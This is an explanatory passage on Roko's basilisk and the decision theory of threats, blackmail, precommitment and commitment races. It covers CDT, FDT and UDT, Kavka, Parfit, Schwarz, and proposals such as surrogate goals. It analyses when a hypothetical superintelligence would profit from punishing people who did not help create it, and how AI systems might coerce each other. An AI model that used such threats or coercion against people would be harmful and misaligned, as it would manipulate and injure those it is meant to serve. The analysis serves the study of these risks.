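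The punisher cannot do this, because the target chooses before the punisher exists. The punisher therefore always has the last clear chance to avoid the damage. It also can't show her a bet or a contract. Schelling stressed that the person threatened must learn of both the threat and the commitment, and remarked that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home.

Reputation is another possible reason to carry out the threat, but probably a weak one here. Schelling pointed out that a threatener may carry out a threat against its immediate interest so that people will believe the next one. A superintelligence could likewise punish past non-helpers to frighten someone who is still making decisions. But Roko imagined a superintelligence without rivals, and the people living under it would learn more from how it treated disobedience in their own time. A comment on LessWrong's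 page accepts that an AI might punish to make its threats credible, then suggests that a utilitarian AI might kill living opponents who threaten its goals. That would be a reason to fear opposing such an AI once it existed, but not a reason to help create it.

### Deterrence and the toxin puzzle

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asked whether a rational person can even *intend* to carry out a threat of this kind. He described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity, so the nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

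Kavka concluded that it could be right to form an intention to retaliate even when retaliating would be wrong, because the intention itself prevents the attack. He also concluded that a fully rational and moral agent could not form this intention, because a person can rationally intend an act only if they see sufficient reason for the act itself, and here the reasons are against retaliating. The agent would first have to corrupt itself by coming to care more about retribution than about innocent lives, or else hand control to what Kavka called a retaliation-agent, such as a vengeful person or a machine that retaliates automatically.

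Roko's superintelligence is good for humanity as a whole, so it resembles Kavka's moral agent, but it has less to gain from corrupting itself. The nation in Kavka's case forms its intention before the enemy decides, and the enemy can find out about it. The punisher has no intention yet when the target decides, so she has nothing to find out. Kavka also observed that deterrence depends only on what the other side believes, so bluffing is usually promising, and he expected few real cases to require a sincere intention. The punisher is especially well placed to bluff, since nobody can spy on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

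Kavka (1983) posed the problem again in *The Toxin Puzzle*, without an enemy or a moral conflict. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you form the intention, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you may then decide not to drink. Kavka thought a rational person would fail to collect. She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she can't sincerely intend to.

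The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if forming the intention is part of the best plan open to her, it is rational for her to keep to the plan and drink. This may not help the punisher, because an argument for keeping one's word need not extend to carrying out a threat. Macintosh (2022) distinguishes two versions of Gauthier's theory. On the 1984 version, both assurances (such as an intention to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma) and threats to retaliate are supposedly rational, while the 1994 version supposedly covers only assurances.

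Macintosh argues that neither version makes either of them rational. In Macintosh's view, a correct theory would approve of both, but only by allowing people to revise their aims. A prisoner, for example, would have to come to care more about keeping his promise than about getting a short sentence. A punisher that revised its aims like this would want to punish, so even CDT would recommend punishing. But the revision would be worth making only if it could still influence somebody, and the targets have already chosen by the time the punisher can revise anything.

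### Parfit's hitchhiker

The logical decision theories give a different reason to keep a commitment. The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, in which a driver stranded in a desert at night offers a stranger a reward for rescuing him. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with amounts that match Newcomb's problem. A driver offers to take a woman dying in the desert to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nothing can force her to pay once they arrive, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

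When she reaches the city, CDT advises her to keep the money, since paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. EDT gives the same advice, because she already knows that the driver rescued her. The driver is likely to see this in her face and leave her behind. A functional theorist treats the driver's judgment as depending on the same decision that she will make in the city, so she compares two policies. If her policy is to pay, her expected loss is

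0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars.

If her policy is to keep the money, the driver leaves her behind 99% of the time, and her expected loss is $990,000. So she pays even though she is already safe.

The example weakens the objection that the punisher can't change the past. The hitchhiker can't change the past either, and she still seems to have a good reason to pay. But she pays after her commitment has worked, while the punisher would have to give something up after its threat has failed, like the UDT chooser who leaves the thousand dollars beside a visibly empty box. Someone could pay the driver without accepting that a commitment should be kept even after it has failed.

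How accurately the driver predicts also matters. If he were right only half the time, a policy of paying would cost the hitchhiker 500,500 dollars on average, and a policy of keeping the money would cost 500,000. The functional theorist would then keep the money, because a policy of paying would no longer make a rescue more likely.

### A causal agent that redesigns itself

A superintelligence that starts out following CDT may not keep following it. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that a CDT agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. He discusses a game from Edward McClennen that shows why such an agent might want to bind itself. Row moves first, and Column sees that move before replying. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

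| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by grabbing, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and plays safe, and each gets 2. If Column could bind itself before Row moves to share with a trusting Row, Row would trust it and Column would get 3. If Column binds itself only after Row has moved, it gives up a point for nothing.

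The same timing limits how a causal agent would redesign itself. If it does so on a Tuesday, its new design can affect what others predict about it on Wednesday but not what they predicted on Monday, so CDT gives it a reason to become an agent that honours only the later predictions. Every target forecasts the punisher's behaviour before the punisher exists, so a causal punisher would redesign itself to ignore all of those forecasts. It might become very good at threatening people it met later, but they would no longer be deciding whether to help create it.

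The punisher might instead follow a logical decision theory from the start, because its designers chose one or its training happened to produce one. Nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow. Its designers could also build in the punishment while people were still deciding whether to help, which would make the machine one of Kavka's retaliation-agents. Human beings would then be making an ordinary threat, which they could publish and prove was real by showing people the code.

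A causal punisher could also try to use Neal's argument about the simulated chooser. If it might be a simulation in the target's head, then its decision to punish could *cause* her to help. But she would have to imagine it in enough detail that it couldn't tell whether it was the simulation or the real punisher. Her forecast is a few steps of general reasoning, which a superintelligence could easily distinguish from its own deliberation.

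### When a policy of punishing pays

The remaining punisher judges whole policies, as UDT does. Whether it should punish depends on how much its policy affects what targets do. Let x be the probability that the target helps if the punisher would punish non-helpers, and y the probability that she helps if it would not. Suppose her help raises the punisher's utility by b, and punishing her lowers it by k.

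Under a policy of punishing, the punisher receives the help with probability x and pays for a punishment with probability 1 − x. The policy is worth

xb − (1 − x)k.

A policy of never punishing is worth yb. Punishing is the better policy only if

(x − y)b > (1 − x)k.

The left side is the value of the extra help that comes from being a real punisher. The right side is the expected cost of punishing people who refuse anyway. Suppose b is $1,000, the donation in the running example, and k is $10.

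| Helps if it would punish (x) | Helps if it wouldn't (y) | Average gain per target from a policy of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −9.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 485.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −19.90 |

If one target in a hundred helps whether or not the punisher would carry out the threat, punishing wastes an average of $9.90 per target. But if half would help a punisher that carries out its threat and only one in a hundred would help a harmless one, punishing is profitable. With 1,000 targets, the punisher would receive $500,000 in donations and spend $5,000 on punishments, compared with an expected $10,000 in donations if it were harmless.

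The row with x and y both at 0.5 describes a public that takes the basilisk seriously but can't tell whether the threat is real. The punisher receives $500 per target on average without punishing anybody, and punishing would only reduce this. However widespread the fear is, the punisher has a motive to punish only if people are more afraid when the threat is real than when it isn't.

In the last row, people are *less* likely to help a superintelligence that would punish them. Roko reacted this way himself when he sided with the pitchfork mob. If enough people respond as he did, a policy of punishing drives helpers away.

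The value of k need not be small either, because a punisher that cares about human welfare must count the target's suffering against punishing. In the running example, the punishment is as bad for the target as losing $1,000,000. If the punisher gives that loss its full weight and y is 0.01, punishing is worthwhile only if x is above about 0.999, so the threat would have to work almost every time. A utilitarian could answer that b is much too low, since Roko's argument assumed that donations would save many lives. A larger b lowers the required x, but x must still be greater than y.

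Schelling held that no threat is too large to deter, because a successful threat is never carried out. Its size is a problem only if it makes the threat hard to believe. This argument applies less well to the punisher, whose threat fails with everyone who doesn't help. A longer torture uses more resources each time the threat is carried out, which is worthwhile only if the added length raises x by enough.

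### Telling a punisher from a bluffer

For a human target today, x and y seem to be equal. In one possible future, a superintelligence punishes non-helpers, and in another, it leaves them alone. Neither machine exists yet or has sent the target anything, so she reads the same posts and has the same nightmares in both cases. She is equally likely to help in either case unless something she can observe now differs between them.

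Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2014 comment. An AI that hoped to influence people by threatening punishment would much prefer that they believe the threat without it having to use any resources to carry it out. He compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does best when the other trusts her and cooperates while she defects. To rule this out, the other player must know a great deal about her. According to Yudkowsky, "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target of such blackmail, even by trying.

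He added that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case someone found a way around them. Readers can't assess those, so his case rests on the two he did describe, the lack of incentive and the lack of knowledge. The lack of knowledge is more serious, because it remains even if the punisher follows UDT.

### Does thinking about the punisher expose you?

Many frightened readers worry that learning about the basilisk puts them in danger. Yudkowsky's angry reply to Roko in 2010, just before he banned the topic, seems to confirm this. He told Roko in capital letters not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because this was "the only possible thing" that would give them a motive to follow through. But in the same comment he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough detail, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

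The condition for punishing shows that this claim is partly right. Thinking about the punisher can give it a motive, but only by making x larger than y, and most thinking doesn't do that. Someone who reads about the basilisk and becomes frightened may be more likely to donate, but that increase is the same whether or not a real punisher will exist. If her chance of helping rises from 0.01 to 0.3 in both cases, x − y is still zero. Hours of anxious thought don't change this, because she learns nothing from them about what a particular machine will do.

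The target's ability to forecast the punisher accurately is also not enough to give the punisher a reason to carry out the threat. If she could forecast the punisher perfectly but would refuse to help regardless, x and y are both zero, and punishing her would cost $10 and could not have gained anything. She would be exposed only if she could forecast the punisher and would give in when she foresaw a punishment. Whether she should be willing to give in is a question about her policy towards threats.

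"The only possible thing" is too strong, however. A superintelligence might punish people out of malice or because somebody programmed it to, and its motive would then not depend on what they had thought. It might also apply one policy to everyone who had heard of the argument. If a few experts could forecast accurately what it would do, their responses might make the policy worthwhile on average, and it could then punish people whose own thinking gave it no motive. But it would use fewer resources if it spared anyone it knew it could not have influenced, and a punisher intelligent enough to carry out the rest of the scheme could probably identify many of these people.

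These exceptions don't support the advice to avoid the subject, because not thinking about malicious machines doesn't make a reader any safer from them.

### What sufficient knowledge would look like

Computer programs can be given the kind of information that human targets lack. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

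This cooperation relies on a threat, which works because each program can check the other's text. Carrying it out doesn't leave a program worse off, since defecting is the better move whatever the other player does. But the arrangement is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space.

Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed this fragility by using proofs about behaviour instead of matching text. Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. If a proof that both cooperate exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. The system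 in which they search for proofs can itself prove this conditional. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

The same method would make a basilisk-like threat work between programs. Suppose the target is a program that helps only if it can prove, from the punisher's code, that the punisher would punish it for not helping. The target helps if the code punishes non-helpers and the proof is within reach, and refuses if the code doesn't punish them, since no such proof exists. This gives x = 1 and y = 0, so the punisher gains the full $1,000 without ever having to punish anyone. A bluff would fail because the target checks what the code does, not what anyone has announced.

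Alice is in this position in the simple version of Roko's argument, since she has read Bob's whole program. A human target would need the code of a particular future superintelligence, good reason to think that somebody will run it, and the ability to prove something about its behaviour. The punisher would also have to know that the target had all this. Yudkowsky granted that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might meet these conditions if both wanted to cooperate, but he asked why anyone would make the same effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

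### Could a rough correlation be enough?

The punisher may not need proof. In the table above, raising x from 0.01 to 0.02 while y stays at 0.01 makes punishing worthwhile, because the punisher loses so little by punishing compared with the value of help. The threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is similarly low.

Punishing can pay even if the target is barely better than chance at forecasting whether the punisher would punish. Suppose her forecast is right 51% of the time, and she helps with probability 0.5 if she expects punishment and 0.01 if she doesn't. Her probability of helping is then x = 0.2599 if the punisher would punish and y = 0.2501 if it wouldn't. The extra help is worth $9.80 on average and the punishments cost $7.40, so punishing pays. The break-even accuracy is about 50.8%, and it would be even closer to 50% if a superintelligence could punish someone for a few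 cents.

This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's point about knowledge, and another argument supports it. The target only has to answer one yes-or-no question about the superintelligence, not understand everything about it, and the reasoning in favour of punishing is short enough for a human to follow. If the punisher follows the same reasoning, her conclusion and its decision might be correlated for the same reason that the choices of two similar people in a Prisoner's Dilemma are.

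The short argument doesn't settle what the punisher will do. The punisher may follow the same steps and then reject the conclusion because of something the target never considered, such as the suffering it would cause or the likelihood that other people would refuse. She would still predict punishment, because her prediction comes from the steps she has read and would be the same whether or not the punisher accepted the conclusion. That makes x and y equal again. The argument also has to include the step that punishing is worthwhile for the punisher, which depends on how well people like her can forecast what it will do. She can't establish that she forecasts it well by assuming that she does.

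A weak correlation could also be negative. If her forecasts were right 49% of the time instead of 51%, a policy of punishing would lose about $17 per target. An accurate forecast could have the same effect if it made her oppose the project. In future, people might learn something useful about a particular superintelligence from its published goals or the character of the company building it, and x and y could then differ. But signs that a machine was likely to torture people would presumably lead many to try to stop it.

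The small accuracy required therefore undermines the claim that only near-perfect knowledge could give the punisher a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone has even that much accuracy. A target who thinks her forecast is slightly better than a coin toss should be able to name an observation that would probably have been different if the future superintelligence were harmless. If she can't, she has no reason to think that x is greater than y, and when they are equal, punishing her isn't worth even a few cents.

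## Deciding whether to be someone who gives in to threats

The sixth premise of the basilisk argument is that giving in to this kind of threat is rational. The usual reply is that a good predictor threatens only the people it expects to give in, because carrying out a threat takes resources and threatening someone who won't yield gains nothing. It therefore leaves known refusers alone, and they never face the punishment.

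If this is right, the target can protect herself just by being someone who refuses to give in. But the reply assumes that the threatener predicts well and does so before committing to the threat.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the reply with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that, if published, would ruin both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to risk ruin, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The program then sends the victim a letter.

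A victim who follows CDT learns from the letter that the program is already running. She can lose 1,000 dollars by paying or 1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays. An evidential theorist also pays, because she already knows the program is running, and refusing would only be evidence that she will lose the 1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees that either victim would pay, and so starts the program. Before the threat, either victim would have paid for a way to commit herself to refusing.

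A functional theorist treats the decision she is making as the same one the blackmailer predicted. If she decides to pay, the blackmailer starts the program and she loses 1,000 dollars, but if she decides to refuse, the blackmailer never starts it and she loses nothing. She would therefore refuse even after receiving the letter, and because the blackmailer knows this, he doesn't send it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she does use the letter as evidence, though she may seem to ignore it. She learns from it that she must decide what to do on receiving blackmail. But when she imagines deciding differently, she doesn't assume that the letter would still have come. A UDT chooser reasons the same way when she leaves the thousand dollars beside an empty box.

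### Precommitting too late

A causal theorist might try to get the same protection by binding herself in advance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe when this works and when it fails. Their example is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly from its source code has built a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to disarm it. If the system follows CDT and knows that the researcher is *about to* obtain its code, it will pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse, since this changes the code the researcher will read.

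In the variant called retro blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the system's original code. The system can then modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the system will modify itself.

The system would clearly benefit from being one that binds itself, because the researcher would work this out from the old code and not release the virus. A CDT system still declines to bind itself, because it reasons that its choice now can't affect what the old copy leads the researcher to predict. If the researcher expects it to bind itself, it won't be blackmailed whatever it does. If the researcher expects otherwise, it will be blackmailed, and will lose $150 million if it has bound itself instead of $100 million. Binding itself therefore never helps and may cost $50 million. Soares and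 Fallenstein calculate that a system certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

Acting sooner wouldn't help such a system, even at the moment of its creation. Before anyone has stolen its code, it reasons that a future blackmailer might consult the original version, which its present choice can't affect.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT needs two repairs. The first is to choose whole policies instead of single acts. With this change, the system refuses in the ordinary case but still pays in the retro case, because it treats the old copy's behaviour as independent of its own. The second repair is to treat the copy's output and the system's own as the same decision. UDT combines both repairs, but Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would be true if a fixed algorithm had a different output.

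The basilisk's target is in a better position than the trading system because the punisher has not judged her yet. If she resolves today to refuse and acts accordingly, she leaves evidence for the punisher to find later. Even a causal theorist therefore has a reason to resolve to refuse, unless the punisher will judge her only on evidence from before today.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Refusing costs nothing when the blackmailer is never wrong. Suppose now that she judges each person correctly with probability R. She threatens a payer with probability R, and the payer loses 1,000 dollars. She threatens a refuser, by mistake, with probability 1 − R, and the refuser loses 1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy when

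1,000,000(1 − R) < 1,000R,

which simplifies to R > 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

| Accuracy (R) | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 999.90 | 100 |

With the same sums of money, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem needs a predictor accuracy of only 0.5005. The required accuracies differ because a correct prediction gives a one-boxer a million dollars but saves someone who refuses a threat only a thousand, while a wrong one costs either of them a million.

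Yudkowsky and Soares also consider imperfect blackmailers, assuming for simplicity that payers always receive a letter. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a functional theorist refuses. They then state that she pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. By their own method, that rate would cost a refuser only $110 on average, so the figure is probably a slip for 0.11%, which would cost her $1,100. The break-even error rate on their assumption is 0.1%, almost exactly the same as in the table.

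FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing blackmail in general. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, a functional theorist pays. The result also depends on the size of the demand. If the blackmailer demands d and threatens a loss of L, refusing is better when the blackmailer's accuracy R is above L/(L + d). In Soares and Fallenstein's example, this threshold is 150/250, or 0.6. The threshold falls as the demand grows relative to the threatened loss. If the blackmailer threatens a billion-dollar loss and demands the same 1,000 dollars, refusing is better only when R is above about 0.999999.

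These calculations treat the blackmailer's behaviour as fixed, but it depends on how many people refuse. Suppose she predicts who will pay with 95% accuracy, and 9,900 out of 10,000 people would pay. She collects $1,000 from each of the 9,405 payers she identifies correctly, about $9.4 million in total, and loses $1 million on each of the five refusers she threatens by mistake. If there were 1,000 refusers instead of 100, she would collect $8.55 million and lose $50 million, so she would give up blackmail. At this accuracy, she stops making a profit once about 2% of people refuse.

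Each refuser therefore protects her neighbours, but while the blackmail continues she loses $50,000 on average, compared with $950 for a payer. Functional theorists may be able to share this protection. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten spend $1,000 to vote. A functional theorist votes because she expects the others to reason as she does. Similarly, a large enough group of people who reason alike could refuse together at a level of predictive accuracy where one person refusing alone would do badly.

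The basilisk's punisher is harder to deter, because carrying out its threat costs it $10 in the running example, not a million. If it is 95% accurate, threatening people is worthwhile as long as about one person in 1,900 gives in because of the threat. A refuser therefore can't rely on others to make the scheme unprofitable and has to hope that the punisher recognises her as a refuser.

Suppose that the punisher knows from its records who helped, and that it spares any non-helper whom it judges would have refused in any case. Let R be the accuracy of this judgment and q, as before, the probability that a punisher exists and would act on its threat. Giving in costs 1,000 dollars. Refusing costs, on average,

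q(1 − R) × 1,000,000.

If R is 0.9, refusing is better for any q below 1 in 100. If R is 0.99, it is better for any q below 1 in 10, and at 0.999 it is no worse than giving in even if the punisher is certain to exist. Against a punisher that tortured every non-helper, the cut-off was 1 in 1,000. The insight into people that makes the punisher frightening also makes refusing safer, because a punisher that knew everything about a person who refuses would know that threatening her was useless.

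### Schwarz's objection

Even if refusing is a good policy on average, it can look absurd to someone who has already received the blackmail letter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and an extremely reliable but not infallible blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter other blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. It doesn't matter to him that people who refuse seldom receive such letters, because "You are being blackmailed," as he writes, and it is too late to choose otherwise.

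The small demand makes the example vivid but also weakens it. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is a good policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. If the blackmailer is right 99.99% of the time, a functional theorist pays the dollar too. The theories disagree only if the blackmailer is so accurate that almost no refuser receives a letter. Schwarz's question about the rare refuser who does receive one is still fair.

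Schwarz answers that a refuser who faces the choice does much worse than a payer who faces it. He grants that people's decision-making can also affect which choices they face, and that an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole life would take this into account. In a world like ours, selfish agents might well do better on average if they followed FDT. But Schwarz would judge the theories by how well they do across many decision problems, however those problems came about, rather than by average success. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

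He also objects that FDT considers more than the effects of a person's own disposition. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. A causal theorist in the same position would have no children and be happier. The man does worse because he treats his father's decision as though it depended on his own, even though his father has already made it.

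People who defended FDT in the comments on Schwarz's post argued that we should judge the policy itself. One pointed out that if the blackmailer is infallible, no one who follows FDT could receive a letter. If the blackmailer is only very reliable, few FDT followers would receive a letter, and their bad luck matters little compared with the benefit to all the refusers who never get one. Another commenter relayed a suggestion by LessWrong user dxu that the person reading the letter might exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

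Neal's argument about simulated choosers gives dxu's suggestion a more literal meaning. If the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation of the victim, whoever reads the letter might be the simulation, in which case her refusal would prevent the real person from being threatened. This settles a causal theorist's choice less neatly than it does in Newcomb's problem, because CDT permits her either to pay or to refuse, depending on which she expects to do. If she expects to pay, the simulation and the real person will both read a letter, so she gives a probability of one half to being the simulation. Refusing would save the real person 1,000 dollars if she is the simulation but cost 999,000 if she is real, so she pays. If she expects to refuse, a perfect blackmailer will never write to the real person, so anyone reading the letter must be the simulation, and she refuses.

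Parfit took a middle position in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats and letting his master see this. One day the master forgets and repeats his threat, just to get a coconut. The former slave ignores him, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, but irrational for him to act on it by ignoring the final threat.

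Schwarz and Parfit both discuss a victim who has already received a threat. The basilisk's target has not received one, so she is closer to the slave deciding what kind of person to become. On that question, Parfit agrees with the people who would refuse to give in.

### Telling threats from trades

A person who ignored every conditional proposal would miss many good bargains, so a natural rule is to accept trades and ignore threats. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, similarly proposes that a friendly artificial superintelligence (ASI) should bind itself not to give in to threats from other superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, while still looking for trades with them.

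To follow the rule, a person has to tell threats from warnings, but both can take the form "do this, or I will do that." Parfit called such a statement a threat if carrying it out would be worse for the speaker too, and a warning if not. By this test, Schelling's price-matching shopkeeper is only giving a warning. But the test depends on the speaker's tastes, since a blackmailer who enjoyed exposing people would be giving warnings.

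Another test takes as its baseline how well off a person would be if the other party had never dealt with her. An offer is a threat if refusing it leaves her worse off than this baseline, and a trade if it doesn't. By this test, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case offers a trade and the mechanical blackmailer makes a threat, although both want 1,000 dollars and refusing either one costs 1,000,000. The following table gives the results when both predict perfectly.

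| | Result of a policy of paying | Result of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | She is rescued and loses 1,000 | She stays in the desert and loses 1,000,000 |
| The blackmailer | She receives a letter and loses 1,000 | She receives no letter and loses nothing |

A functional decision theorist pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer without defining what counts as a threat, because being willing to pay the driver makes rescue more likely, while being willing to pay the blackmailer makes blackmail more likely.

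Someone who relies on the rule itself has to choose a baseline, and often more than one is reasonable. Suppose the law requires drivers to rescue stranded travellers. The driver is still offering a trade compared with an empty road, but compared with what he owes the traveller, he is threatening to leave her to die. Taxes raise a different problem. A government that fines people for not paying is making a threat by most definitions, but it doesn't decide whom to tax by predicting who will pay, so being someone who refuses wouldn't protect a citizen from the fine.

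Whether an incentive counts as a threat depends on the baseline, and a superintelligence could exploit this ambiguity. A policy of torturing people who didn't help it is a threat by any ordinary baseline. But suppose it instead gives helpers a thousand years of happiness and does nothing to anyone else. This is a generous trade compared with a world without superintelligence, but a threat to withhold happiness compared with a world where a kind superintelligence gives it to everybody.

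Some demands for money are neither threats nor trades. In what Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, a trading system thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay her $100 million if it received a certain letter. She sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

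The researcher can't cause or prevent the scandal, so she isn't threatening anything. Yet a system that follows EDT pays, because paying after receiving the letter proves there is no scandal. It has a 99.6% chance of losing $100 million. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, and they receive the letter only in the rare case where the scandal is real and the money is lost anyway. A rule against giving in to threats wouldn't protect the EDT system, which needs to stop treating good news as a reason to pay.

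### Commitment races

A policy of refusing works because the threatener considers how people will respond before deciding whether to threaten them. A threatener could instead commit to the threat without considering this. Kokotajlo (2019) described the resulting difficulty in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post whose claims he labelled strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

He was concerned with agents that look only at the future consequences of their actions and ignore whether their current options result from past bullying. He called such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and cowards, because they yield to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage, like Schelling's driver who lets the other see that he can't stop. But if both drivers make themselves unable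 to stop before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

Kokotajlo explains that who moves "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Agents learn about each other as they think, and each adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that works out what the other will do before committing has, in effect, moved second. This creates pressure to commit early, before thinking very much, and an agent that does so may make a bad commitment.

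Committing to resist bullies can also end in disaster if the two sides define bullying differently. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. To see how these can disagree, suppose that Ann and Ben are dividing $100 and Ann has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of gains, which is $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have received. Ann could have received at most $50 and Ben $100, so she gets $33.33 and he gets $66.67. If Ann is committed to the Nash solution and Ben to the other, their claims add up to $116.67, and each will punish the other as a bully.

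The basilisk might commit itself to torturing all non-helpers without checking which of them would have refused anyway. With the figures in the running example, this commitment is worthwhile for the basilisk if more than 1 in 101 targets give in because of it. Refusers would then be tortured along with everyone else who didn't help, so refusing doesn't guarantee safety, even if the basilisk is rational by its own standards when it commits itself.

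But an early commitment is useful only if the other side learns about it. The target has learned of none, so she has nothing to adapt to. The punisher has no reason to hurry, since it comes into existence too late to influence her and can take as long as it likes to consider whether torture makes sense.

### Answers to the race

One answer to commitment races is to make greedy demands unprofitable. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on the division, and get nothing otherwise. If one demands $6, the other, who thinks $5 is fair, can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The greedy player then receives slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more, however early he committed himself. In the comments on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, one reader defends such refusals even against an opponent who has turned himself into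 an unthinking machine, because they punish his earlier decision to become one. This works only if he took such refusals into account when he made it.

The post proposes that each side should choose its commitment before simulating the other, and should make the penalties for a clash proportionate. In its main example, two agents divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each will destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each and destroy one point of each other's share. They then punish each other for the losses, and each ends up with 47%. This is much better than a war, but the damage grows quickly as the demands increase. If both demanded 60% under the same rule, each would end up with 20%.

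Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the solution. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent who had committed without knowing about the exception. This would spare it from fighting such opponents without attracting more of them, since by definition they didn't know about it. But if sensible agents make this exception, committing blindly works after all. The author, who had given the solution a 75% chance of working, then claimed only that small overlaps needn't lead to disaster.

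Other researchers try to make clashes less harmful without deciding who should win them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the name in a blog post the following year. An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless token. It responds to threats against the token as it would have responded to threats against what it originally valued, so a threatener can target the token and expect the same concessions. If the negotiation fails, the threatener destroys the token and nobody suffers.

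Oesterheld later developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines it as a change in how agents bargain that makes every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree about what is fair, so Ann and Ben could both benefit from one while still using different formulas. Such a change can also leave each side's bargaining power the same.

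*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines how agents could achieve these improvements through commitments that others can verify afterwards. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might rule the improvements out by making incompatible commitments too early. The work is still at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, outside experts at a February 2026 workshop stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test AI models for clearly bad bargaining behaviour.

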